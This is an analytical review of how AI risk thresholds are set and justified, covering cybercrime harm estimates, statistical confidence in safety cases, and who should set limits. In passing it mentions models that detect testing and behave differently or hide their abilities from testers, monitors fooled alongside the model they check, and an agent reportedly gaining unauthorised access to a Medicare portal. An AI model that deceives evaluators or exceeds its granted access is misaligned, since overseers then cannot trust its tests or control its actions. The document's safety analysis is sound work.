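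Suppose, as an invented example, that experts think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model can run a large fraud campaign. They give it a test that a capable model would pass 90% of the time and an incapable one 30% of the time. If the model passes, the probability rises to 43% by Bayes' rule, and the network's estimates of the number of attacks and victims change accordingly.

The network can combine different types of evidence. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment on phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or money. In it, 54% of people clicked a link in messages that AI had researched and written. Human experts had about the same success rate, while the rate for traditional messages was 12%. Other parts of the network could use crime statistics or reports from security companies. Analysts can also reason from effects to causes, for example by entering a sudden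 rise in successful attacks and seeing which causes become more probable.

Jackson and colleagues criticise existing thresholds for treating an AI model as risky above a fixed level of ability and safe below it. Probabilities describe the danger better, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model, which requires a limit on the probability. Jackson and colleagues accept that defining intolerable risk is "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

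Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. A network's diagram also needs regular maintenance, because attackers may find methods it leaves out, and updating the probabilities would not add the missing paths.

### A worked case for cybercrime

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to calculate minimum thresholds that every developer could share and outsiders could check. For each type of misuse, they calculate

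expected harm per year = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. They estimate the harm that AI adds to each type of attack and sum the results. They then multiply by an exposure factor, which represents how much of this harm remains when the developer restricts access. Ordinary public access has a factor of 1.

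Their baseline is an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total includes spending on defence but leaves out some losses, such as stolen intellectual property. Losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

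They divide the $500 billion among ten types of crime. For one type of phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, for a total of $80 billion a year. They then assume that public access to an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 20% more attempts, and that 12% of the extra attempts would succeed. Those extra attempts would add $19.2 billion in losses. Across all ten types of crime, they estimate that access to the model would add $67.9 billion a year.

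To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of its level under public access. The table shows the added harm per year under different forms of access.

| Who can use the AI model | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with a copy to download | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
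| The public, through the developer's service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The 1.5% would be about 7.4% with the lowest baseline and 0.7% with the highest. (The paper describes the percentage as scaling linearly with the baseline, but by its own formula a larger baseline gives a smaller percentage.)

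Most of the paper's other inputs are assumptions. The paper uses the structure of SaferAI's method, but does not yet include expert panel estimates or simulations. It sets the figures for the ten types of crime so that they total $500 billion, so the finding that about 73% of the added harm comes from common, low-skill crimes is a result of those choices. The exposure factors for vetted customers also have no source. If the true exposure were a little more than three times as high, even vetted access would exceed $1 billion at the central baseline.

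Anterola and colleagues also have two conflicting estimates of how often an AI model like Mythos Preview would complete an advanced attack. A simulated test gives 60%, while multiplying the estimated success rates of the separate stages gives 8.4%. They use the 60% figure. Using the lower one would reduce the total estimated harm only to about $52 billion, because most of it comes from simpler crimes.

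The calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders, which could be large for those simpler crimes. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from them, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, and if it prevented all of it, to $18.25 billion. The paper therefore makes only one strong claim, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion a year in harm across the whole baseline range. That conclusion would hold despite large errors in the estimates, but it depends on $1 billion being a sensible limit.

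### Where the $1 billion comes from

Anterola and colleagues took the $1 billion figure from new AI laws in California and New York, which use it to define catastrophic harm. The California figure applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is an annual total. A hundred thousand frauds of $10,000 each would add up to $1 billion, but most people would not call any of them a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this. They use $1 billion only as a rough reference and say that exceeding it would not mean that any incident met the legal definition.

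Besides the mismatch in units, the legal figure, like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, concerns only severity, not how much expected harm is acceptable. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could come from many small frauds or from a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and people might reasonably accept one but not the other.

So the calculation estimates the harm, but the limit has to be chosen separately. If the limit were $100 billion, public access would pass at the central baseline. One could defend a $1 billion limit as a small addition to existing losses (0.2% of $500 billion), as the NRC did with its 0.1% rule for nuclear plants, but that would also be a policy choice.

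A derived limit would also depend on the benefits of access, which the paper does not estimate. If public access were worth $200 billion a year to legitimate users and vetted access $20 billion, public access would be better on average, even after subtracting $67.9 billion in harm. If public access were worth only $60 billion, vetted access would be better with the same estimate of harm.

### A trigger that does not depend on the calculation

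Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer add safeguards once its AI model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network. They do not use the $1 billion to set this threshold. The test has a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

In ten attempts each, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it twice and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it six times. In April 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High risk and added safeguards, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview. The proposed rule would have required both companies to act.

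The paper considers a limit such as a 5% completion rate, but prefers to distinguish only between zero and non-zero rates because a specific value "requires defending the chosen value". It also argues that a first completion marks a real change in ability, since no AI model achieved one before 2026.

A zero or non-zero rule still depends on chosen numbers. More computing improves performance on this test, with no sign yet of a limit, so an AI model that fails with 100 million tokens might succeed with more. The test uses a fixed token budget for this reason. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that completes the attack 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but a 92% chance in fifty. Choosing the number of attempts therefore also determines how capable a model must be before it is likely to trigger the rule.

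To prevent a single lucky success from deciding the result, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But the Clopper–Pearson interval it uses has a lower end above zero whenever there is at least one success, so the requirement has no effect and one success is still enough. For one success in ten attempts, for example, the 95% interval starts at about 0.25%.

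The harm estimates do not support putting the trigger at the first completion either. According to the paper's figures, an AI model with no completions would add about $49.9 billion a year in harm if the public could use it. To stay below $1 billion, its developer would have to reduce exposure to about 2% of public access, even though the model would not trigger the rule. Going from no completions to six in ten increases the estimated harm by only about a third.

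Anterola and colleagues say the trigger "does not depend on the dollar calculation" and would stand even if the harm estimates changed. They say the risk model instead explains why a first completion matters and which forms of access need scrutiny. It also shows what auditors should measure, such as how often criminals get through a developer's customer checks. Like Koessler and colleagues, they want risk estimates to inform thresholds but not to decide releases by themselves.

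The answer is convincing about access, because the table shows a far larger difference between public and vetted access than between a model with no completions and Mythos Preview. It therefore makes sense to check whether vetting works as well as the authors assume. The answer is less convincing about the first completion, because most of the estimated harm occurs without one. The better argument for using the first completion as a trigger is that outsiders can check it and companies will find it hard to dispute. Those are good reasons to share a threshold, but they would also apply to other easily observed milestones, such as the first completion of half the steps.

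### Biological weapons and automated AI research

Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological weapons. Cybercrime happens often enough for data to correct a bad estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks have almost no modern record. Experts would have to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the casualties for events that have never happened.

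The available tests don't fill the gap. The paper identifies none that covers the whole process, has been validated by outside researchers and still leaves room for AI models to improve. In Anthropic's trials, people with help from one model scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. With a later model the ratio rose to 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The next model seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and were reported without confidence intervals, so the differences may be due to chance.

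An AI system that scores highly on knowledge tests may also have little effect on the overall risk while the practical stages of an attack remain difficult. If an attack requires several stages, raising the chance of success at one of them from 50% to 100% can at most double the chance that the whole attack succeeds. However, the paper warns that automated laboratories and specialised biological software are weakening the practical barriers.

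They therefore describe only the form a threshold might take. An AI system would cross it if it multiplied the estimated chance of success by more than a set ratio, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulations, and if the increase came from the stages that are now hardest. Even with better evidence, someone would have to choose the ratio and the percentile.

For automated AI research, the authors think it is not yet feasible to model the paths to harm, so they look for a minimum that the leading companies have already accepted. Anthropic's threshold was twice the normal rate of progress for a year, and OpenAI's was five times the normal rate for "several months". If "several" means three, both produce 12 extra months of normal progress: (2 − 1) × 12 = (5 − 1) × 3. The authors propose a threshold of five times the normal rate for at least three months.

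The measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Mythos Preview scored 161, which is 16 points more than an Anthropic model released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 43.6 points a year, or about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

This test can miss a large acceleration. A company that progressed at four times the trend for a year would gain 36 months' worth of extra progress without crossing the threshold. The test also measures only progress made before the newest AI model could contribute to research, and it cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may require more safeguards whatever its cause, and that companies can adopt stricter limits of their own. Neither the figure of five nor Anthropic's doubling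 has a stated link to a probability of harm.

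## How much confidence must a safety case give, and can the evidence supply it?

A risk model shows that a system meets its threshold only if the model is right. Residual doubt, the probability that a safety case's argument or evidence is wrong, is therefore also a source of risk, and it can be far larger than the risk the developer reports.

### How doubt adds to risk

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, calculated how much risk doubt can add. They considered software that must work on demand, such as the system that protects a nuclear reactor. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that the system fails at most once in a million demands. That leaves open how often it fails if the expert is wrong, and in the worst case it always fails. If x is the doubt and y is the claimed limit on the probability of failure, the worst case follows in three steps:

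1. With probability 1 − x, the claim is true and the system fails with a probability of at most y.
2. With probability x, the claim is false and the system is certain to fail.
3. The total probability of failure is therefore at most (1 − x)y + x, which equals x + y − xy.

For the expert in the example, the total is about 1%, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Halving the expert's doubt would halve the total, but strengthening the claim to one in a billion would still leave the total at about 1%. Similarly, if a developer is 95% confident that its model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing a disaster, then allowing for the worst case, it has guaranteed only that the chance is below about 5%.

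A risk threshold limits how much doubt a safety case can contain. An expert who claims a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 needs 99.91% confidence in that claim to guarantee a rate no higher than 1 in 1,000. To guarantee 1 in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence, whatever rate they claimed. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express that much confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

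Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a similar point about global catastrophes in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A tiny calculated probability of disaster is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound. If a flaw in the argument is much more likely than the calculated disaster, the calculation is a poor guide to the risk. For example, Dar and colleagues put the risk from the RHIC collider at no more than 1 in 50 million. Suppose their argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would have left a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw would have added a risk of 1 in 10 million, five times their bound.

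### How much confidence a threshold requires

It is often much too pessimistic to assume that disaster is certain if a safety case is wrong. A safety case might wrongly conclude that a chatbot can't help with a biological weapon, but a disaster would still require somebody to attempt an attack and succeed. If x is the probability that the safety case is wrong, q is the probability of disaster when it is wrong, and y is the upper limit on that probability when it is right, the total risk is at most xq + (1 − x)y.

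The table shows how much confidence a developer needs for different values of q if the safety case claims a risk ten times lower than the threshold. That margin leaves some room for doubt.

| Risk threshold | Disaster is certain if the case is wrong | 1 in 100 chance | 1 in 1,000 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.991% | 99.1% | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99991% | 99.991% | 99.91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999991% | 99.9991% | 99.991% |

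Safeguards that still work when the safety case is wrong lower q, and so reduce the confidence the case must provide. For instance, a developer might restrict who can use a model or prepare to withdraw it quickly.

But the estimate of q needs its own argument, which may also be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues mention an expert who is sure that the claimed failure rate is wrong by no more than a factor of 100. With that assumption, 99% confidence in a claim of one in a million would limit the chance of failure to about two in a million, instead of the worst-case 1%. They warn that such assumptions are harder to defend than the worst case. q can also be high. If Anthropic's "somewhat likely" chance of preventing a catastrophe from a severely misaligned model means 60%, q is 40%.

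Doubt also raises the risk in less extreme models. If someone estimates a failure rate of 0.3%, the true rate could be 10% but can't be below zero, so the estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled an expert who considered 0.3% the most likely rate but was only about 67% confident that it was below 1%. The average of the expert's possible rates, weighted by probability, was about 1%, more than three times the most likely rate.

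They found a similar pattern when they asked 12 safety specialists to judge a system from a nuclear industry case study. Three doubters gave very high failure rates. The main group was about 90% confident that the failure rate was below 1%, yet its judgements implied an average failure rate of about 1%.

Two of the three authors had also helped propose that developers should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", by analogy with ALARP. This standard would give developers a reason to keep checking a system even when the checks don't change it. But like ALARP, it would not set a particular level of confidence.

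### What testing can show

The simplest evidence for a low failure rate is a long series of tests without a failure. If a system fails each test with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour would require 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

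Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would on average run for more than a million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would on average wait 114 years for the first failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also concluded that nobody could demonstrate such low failure rates for complex software. They did not consider the aviation limit excessive, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it would still allow about a 10% chance of at least one failure of a given critical system. A limit can therefore be reasonable even if nobody can show by testing that a system meets it.

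Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the common faults show up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Butler and Finelli estimated that engineers would have to remove 17 faults for one program to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take 42 years even if tests ran 1,000 times faster than normal use.

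Another approach is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and let the majority decide. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two or more fail together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Testers can't easily confirm independence, because they would have to show that joint failures are as rare as the whole system's failures are supposed to be.

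AI developers face the same difficulty when they combine safeguards. If a company builds a monitor from the same model that the monitor checks, one trick might work on both.

### Why AI tests are weaker evidence

AI developers can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies could complete 3 billion hours of tests in about four months, so the hours required may be less of an obstacle than they were for aircraft software. But the 3/p rule assumes that the tests are independent and represent real use, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI tests.

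Suppose a developer tests a model on 30,000 dangerous requests, consisting of 100 rewordings of each of 300 basic requests. If the model responds the same way to every rewording of a given request, the developer has only 300 independent tests. Passing them all supports a failure rate below 1%, whereas passing 30,000 independent tests would support a rate below 1 in 10,000.

It is even harder to make tests representative. Littlewood and Strigini warned that testers could not use results from one environment to predict how reliable software would be in another. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect it to and what other systems it interacts with. They describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature. Attackers also look for the few requests that work, so a request that would appear once in a billion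 ordinary conversations might be the only one an attacker sends. A model that can detect when it is being tested might also behave differently in real use.

More tests of the same kind cannot reduce this doubt. If the tests represent real use, someone who began by considering every failure rate equally likely would, after 30,000 successes, put the chance of failure on the next attempt at about 1 in 30,000. But suppose there is a 1% chance that the tests are unrepresentative, and that the failure rate in real use would then be 1%. This adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, about three times the risk that remains if the tests are representative.

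The 3/p rule also requires testers to recognise a failure, so, as Butler and Finelli noted, they must determine whether each answer is right as well as run the test. This may be simple when a program calculates an altitude, but an expert might need days to decide whether an AI model's laboratory plan would work. Since an update can introduce new faults, the developer also can't assume the previous version's results still apply.

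Engineers in other industries don't rely on testing alone. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because its designers took care throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want AI safety cases to include evidence from the whole of development, such as changes to a model's training that limit what it learns about weapons. Such evidence could reduce the doubt that remains after testing, though someone would still have to judge how much.

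### An attempt to measure confidence in an AI safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in a safety case. They started from a published safety case template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to create unacceptable cyber risk, and applied Assurance 2.0, a method from Bloomfield and Rushby's *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024). Reviewers using this method check the argument's logic and evidence, search for objections that could defeat it, and decide whether they can accept the remaining doubts. They estimate probabilities only for arguments that pass the check on logic and evidence.

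Barrett and colleagues expanded one part of the template with hypothetical details. It claims that, if a new type of AI-enabled attack appeared, the developer would take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it:

- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days.
- The company takes the model offline within one more day.

Each of these claims needs evidence and an assumption that connects it to the claim. The argument also assumes no delays between the three stages, which makes seven parts in all.

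For illustration, they assumed that the evidence made the three claims 60%, 90% and 80% probable, and assigned probabilities to the four assumptions as well. Multiplying all seven gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, gave a negative number that they rounded up to zero.

For overall confidence to reach 95%, each of the seven parts would need about 99.3%. A complete safety case has many more parts. If it had 100, all independent and necessary, each would need about 99.95%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could be even 99.3% confident in claims about, for example, whether a company's executives would shut down a profitable model.

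These calculations probably understate confidence in some cases. They treat the parts as independent, although the same staff and budget might support both the monitoring and the shutdown. They also penalise thoroughness, because every uncertain claim an author adds lowers the total. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby give little weight to the absolute figures and recommend using them for comparisons, such as finding which part of an argument most needs work.

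### A panel of simulated experts

A real safety case would need better inputs than assumed ones. Barrett and colleagues proposed getting them from a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. They used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing a summary of everyone's answers. The process ended after five rounds, or earlier if the estimates were close together.

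They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. It also gave fewer extreme probabilities. This result is promising for ordinary forecasts, but the questions did not test whether the panel could judge flaws in a safety case.

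The panel then considered eight objections to the cyber template and gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. These included the objections that serious attacks may remain undisclosed (69%) and that developers have a financial reason not to shut a model down (67%). The panel gave a probability of 19% to the eighth objection, that a model might scheme to hide its abilities from testers.

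Over ten repetitions, the estimates for each objection varied by only about 4 to 7 percentage points, which shows that the method is repeatable but not that it is accurate. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may make the same mistakes, and giving them different job titles does not make them independent. A small model's 19% is a poor basis for deciding whether a much more capable one might deceive its testers.

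Barrett and colleagues also identified a doubt that any panel would find hard to measure. The template relies on monitoring to catch attacks nobody has thought of. If the monitoring might fail, reviewers have to estimate the harm from those attacks, but they can't describe the attacks well enough to do so.

The attempt was still useful for finding weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers first investigate objections that are likely to be right, would damage the argument most and are easy to check. They also suggest supporting an important claim with several different arguments. If two independent arguments each had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 0.25%. But like the three versions of a program, two arguments can share a mistake, such as trust in the same flawed test.

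### When formulas for confidence go wrong

Many engineers distrust calculations of confidence. In an interview study of 19 safety practitioners, which Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed 12 techniques that calculate confidence in a conclusion from confidence in the evidence. For nine of them, they found realistic cases in which the technique gave an implausible answer. For the other three, they had no suitable worked example from which to build such a case.

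One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples involved a system with 21 hazards. When there was good evidence that engineers had dealt with every hazard, the technique rated the support for the system's safety at 0.80 out of 1. When they made the evidence for one hazard almost worthless, the rating fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards kept it high. The argument was still acceptable under the technique.

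They then described 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the quality of the evidence. The rating fell from 0.77 to 0.08, and the argument failed under the technique. The result depended on how the analyst divided the hazards.

For another technique, they varied the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Reducing it from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. Someone with almost no confidence in the list should not be 86% confident that the system is safe.

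According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby expect Assurance 2.0 to avoid such results because reviewers check the argument before calculating anything and the calculations are cautious. Multiplying the confidence figures prevents good evidence from hiding bad evidence, since one low figure lowers the whole product. But the product also depends on how the author divides the case. A hazard with 1% doubt contributes 99%, but if the author splits it into ten smaller hazards with 1% doubt each, together they contribute about 90%. A developer could therefore raise its score by writing a less detailed case.

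Graydon and Holloway argue that even if reviewers have no better way to assess confidence, a number of unknown quality can be riskier than an equally uncertain description, because readers tend to trust the number's precision. They would want evidence that different analysts reach similar results, and that systems with higher confidence scores have fewer accidents. They also point out that a technique that always reported "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable but uninformative. That is a good reason to be cautious about the simulated panel, which gave seven different objections almost the same probability.

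### Does every decision imply a number anyway?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reposted in autumn 2026. They argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents involving similar drivers, but there are no comparable past events for extinction caused by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids partly because they understand the physics, but they have no equivalent theory of AI. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement and may be no more than guesses.

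Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting in general, and accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. But they object to governments using these estimates to restrict what people do, because a government owes the public a justification that does not depend on beliefs reasonable people can reject. A government that banned the open release of AI models, for example, would burden companies and users because of a risk that nobody can measure.

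One reply is that governments can't avoid the numbers, because every decision implies one. Suppose the gains and losses from a system justify releasing it only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1%. A government that allows its release is then acting as if the chance is below 1%. If the government refuses to estimate the chance, nobody can examine that assumption.

The reply is correct about what a decision implies, but it does not improve the estimates. The 1% threshold is calculated from the gains and losses, so it is not evidence of whether the true probability is above or below 1%. A government might also decide on other grounds, such as a presumption that an activity is allowed unless someone has shown it to be dangerous.

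The objection that risk estimates are unreliable applies to reassuring estimates too, so how to act on the uncertainty should depend on who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on a government that wants to restrict AI, but in a safety case it falls on the developer. The developer therefore can't argue in its defence that the estimates are unreliable.

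## Who should set the threshold, and is a shared convention good enough?

A developer that has to prove its system safe needs to know how much it must prove. If the developer chooses that standard itself, it can set the standard as low as it likes.

### The argument for public authority

People can decide how much risk to take with their own lives, but an AI developer decides mostly for others, who often don't know about the decision and can't opt out. The usual democratic answer is that nobody may impose a serious risk on strangers without permission from an authority those strangers can influence, such as a legislature or a regulator it has created. A developer that counts only its own losses would also tolerate far more risk than society should.

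A company that honestly counted everyone's gains and losses would still need permission, because it would have to make value judgements, such as what a life is worth, and engineers have no special expertise in those. According to the OECD's account of the 2025 summit in Paris, putting a probability on a risk can hide such judgements.

The people at risk may also live outside the developer's country. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a reporting portal for Australia's Medicare statistics. Australians had no say in how much risk of such an incident OpenAI should accept. In November their government announced mandatory safety standards and a new regulator to enforce them.

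The main objection to regulators setting the threshold is that they know too little and move too slowly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Australian announcement did not give a start date or specify which companies or models the rules would cover. In the United States, the White House drafted an order for a public-private AI regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, as 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Some people planning an industry alternative also doubt that the government's testing centre has the resources to test frontier models properly.

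This objection is stronger against letting regulators design tests than against letting them choose the acceptable risk. A regulator could set a yearly limit on the probability of a disaster, and specialists could translate it into test scores and revise the scores as models change. The limit would need revising less often, because people's tolerance for the risk of a disaster that kills thousands doesn't change with each new model.

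A more serious problem is that a government with the authority to set a limit can still set a bad one. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax", according to Fladgate. A government that believes this has little reason to set a strict limit. Governments also answer only to their own citizens. In November 2026, Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies signed a declaration that includes a promise to develop common technical standards. But the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

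### What 166 experts said

The OECD and researchers from Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts who should set thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 166 people from government, business, universities and civil society, out of 379 invited. In autumn 2024 they rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

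| Who should set thresholds? | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The panels would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected. This leaves most of the problem unsolved, because someone still has to decide who gets a seat and how the members vote. A panel of ten company representatives and two members of the public, for example, would also be a panel of stakeholders.

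Participants supported input from the public less (an average of 0.66) than input from AI companies (1.12) or academic and research institutions (1.43), although they also strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54). Some argued that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That objection applies to judging whether a test is valid, but it is a poor reason not to ask people how much risk they are willing to bear.

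The experts wanted thresholds to have reasons behind them (1.42) but did not agree on what kind. For risk thresholds, they gave similar, fairly weak support to expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday life (−0.02). About a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, a higher share than for any other statement.

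Survey participants agreed much more about checking thresholds. The most popular statement in the survey was that outsiders should be able to verify them (1.56), and participants preferred accredited third parties (1.28) as verifiers to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

Private-sector participants were less enthusiastic about some forms of outside control. Their support for telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold averaged 0.5, against 1.33 among everyone else. They were also roughly neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), which the others supported (0.70). This could reflect self-interest, or more experience of how hard it is to estimate risk. Only about a fifth of participants worked in the private sector, so their averages depend on few people.

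The survey is better evidence of what specialists think than of what the public would accept. About 61% of participants lived in the United States, Britain or France. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, an omission that may have implied they are. They also ran an open online consultation, but only 45 people took part. Twelve stressed expert assessment and eight stressed public consultation.

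### What the law requires

Governments have so far mostly required developers to set their own thresholds. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define and justify their criteria for accepting systemic risks, which are dangers of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They must also add a safety margin to allow for uncertainty.

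The Code names four risks that signatories must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's framework for meeting its legal obligations covers all four. But the Code lets each company decide what level of each risk is acceptable. A company that considers a model dangerous at a test score of 20% might add safeguards at 15%. That margin protects against errors in the test, but it doesn't help much if the danger really begins at 5%.

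California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain causes, such as help with weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose such a risk, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own published framework. The law doesn't specify how probable a harm must be for the risk to count as "material", or what probability is acceptable.

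New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't set an acceptable probability either. The version the legislature first passed used a figure of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but lawmakers later adopted California's definition.

SB 53 does not explain why it sets the line at 50 people or $1 billion. Papers from the legislature may give a reason, but the changes in the figures look more like negotiation and copying than calculation. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used $500 million. The two figures in the current definition also don't match if a life is valued at $10 million, as U.S. agencies value it. Fifty deaths would then be equivalent to $500 million in damage, half the law's dollar figure. Lawmakers might reasonably treat deaths as worse than that, but then the definition contains a value judgement that the law doesn't defend.

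This may not matter much when a threshold defines which harms to report. If both states use the same figures, a company can write one document for both, and a threshold of 60 people would probably have worked as well as 50.

### The case for an agreed number

The philosopher David Lewis analysed this kind of agreement in *Convention* (1969). He argued that people follow a convention because they expect others to follow it, even though a different one would have served as well. Driving on the right is the usual example. Nobody needs to prove that the right is better than the left, and it would be dangerous for drivers to wait for proof before choosing a side.

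People can also reach such agreements without a good argument for the option they choose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon, because they expected the other person to think of it too. Round numbers such as one in a million may attract regulators for the same reason.

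An agreed threshold has practical advantages over a slightly better one that only one company uses. It makes companies easier to audit and compare, and it makes a careful company less likely to lose customers to a reckless one. It is also harder to weaken gradually. Schelling pointed out that enemies in a war can keep to a rule of using no poison gas more easily than a rule of using only some, because "some" has no obvious stopping point. Anterola and colleagues' cyber threshold has a similar advantage because it changes the rules at the first completed attack.

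But safety thresholds differ from driving rules in two ways. One is that a driver who breaks the rule is likely to crash, while a developer that breaks an agreed limit may profit. Suppose two companies agree on a limit, with these invented yearly profits for the first company:

| | Its rival keeps the limit | Its rival breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the limit | $10 billion | $5 billion |
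| It breaks the limit | $14 billion | $9 billion |

Each company earns $10 billion if both keep the limit and $9 billion if both break it, so both would prefer that both keep it. But each earns $4 billion more by breaking the limit, whatever its rival does, so an agreement alone would not hold. To deter violations, the expected penalty would have to exceed $4 billion. If auditors caught only half of violations, the penalty for each one caught would have to exceed $8 billion. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A company might still keep to the agreement to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits, but the law adds little to those incentives.

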